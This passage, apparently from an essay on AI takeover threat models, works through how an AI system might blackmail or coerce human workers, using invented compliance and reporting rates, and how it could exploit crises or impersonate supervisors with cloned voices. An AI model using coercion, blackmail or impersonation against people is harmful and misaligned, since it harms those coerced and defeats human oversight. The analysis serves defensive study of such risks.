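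Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems. She thinks that if the number fell to thousands or hundreds, "a small number of coerced people or willing defectors" would become very important in takeover scenarios.

The number of workers an AI system needs matters a lot. Under the invented rates, 5 percent of the people it threatens comply and 20 percent report it. To get 10 million compliant workers, it would have to threaten 200 million people, and 40 million would report it. To get 1,000, it would have to threaten 20,000, and 4,000 would report it. Neither scheme could stay secret, but a group of 1,000 might be small enough to guard or isolate, though that would take more than compromising pictures.

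Sustained work also gives each person many chances to change their mind. Suppose 100 coerced workers each have a 1 percent chance of reporting in any month. The chance that nobody reports is 37 percent in the first month and less than one in 100,000 over a year. One person can stay silent for much longer, as Vassall did, but the KGB paid him, flattered him and asked for work he could do alone.

All of this assumes that institutions still function. A threat of exposure works only if the target fears how a spouse, employer, newspaper or court would react, and reporting works only if someone is there to take the report. In a severe crisis, with the power out and the government in disarray, reporting might seem pointless, but so might hiding an affair. A commander trying to keep a base running during an attack is unlikely to hold an inquiry into a webcam video. Once exposure stops mattering,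 the blackmailer needs a different threat, such as violence or cutting off food, medicine or electricity. People might also cooperate because they think the AI system is going to win.

The early hours of a crisis may be more dangerous than a complete collapse, because the target still fears exposure but no longer trusts anyone to help. An AI system could try to create that distrust without a real crisis, by claiming that it already controls the security office or by answering in a supervisor's voice. According to 24 Chasa's *Измамите с дийпфейк с драстично увеличение през последната година*, which relays a Guardian report, the Harvard researcher Fred Heiding considers voice cloning already excellent but thinks fake video can still improve. Even so, a finance officer in Singapore paid out almost $500,000 because he believed he was on a video call with his company's management. An operator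 reporting a threat is safer speaking in person to someone he knows than calling a number on his phone.
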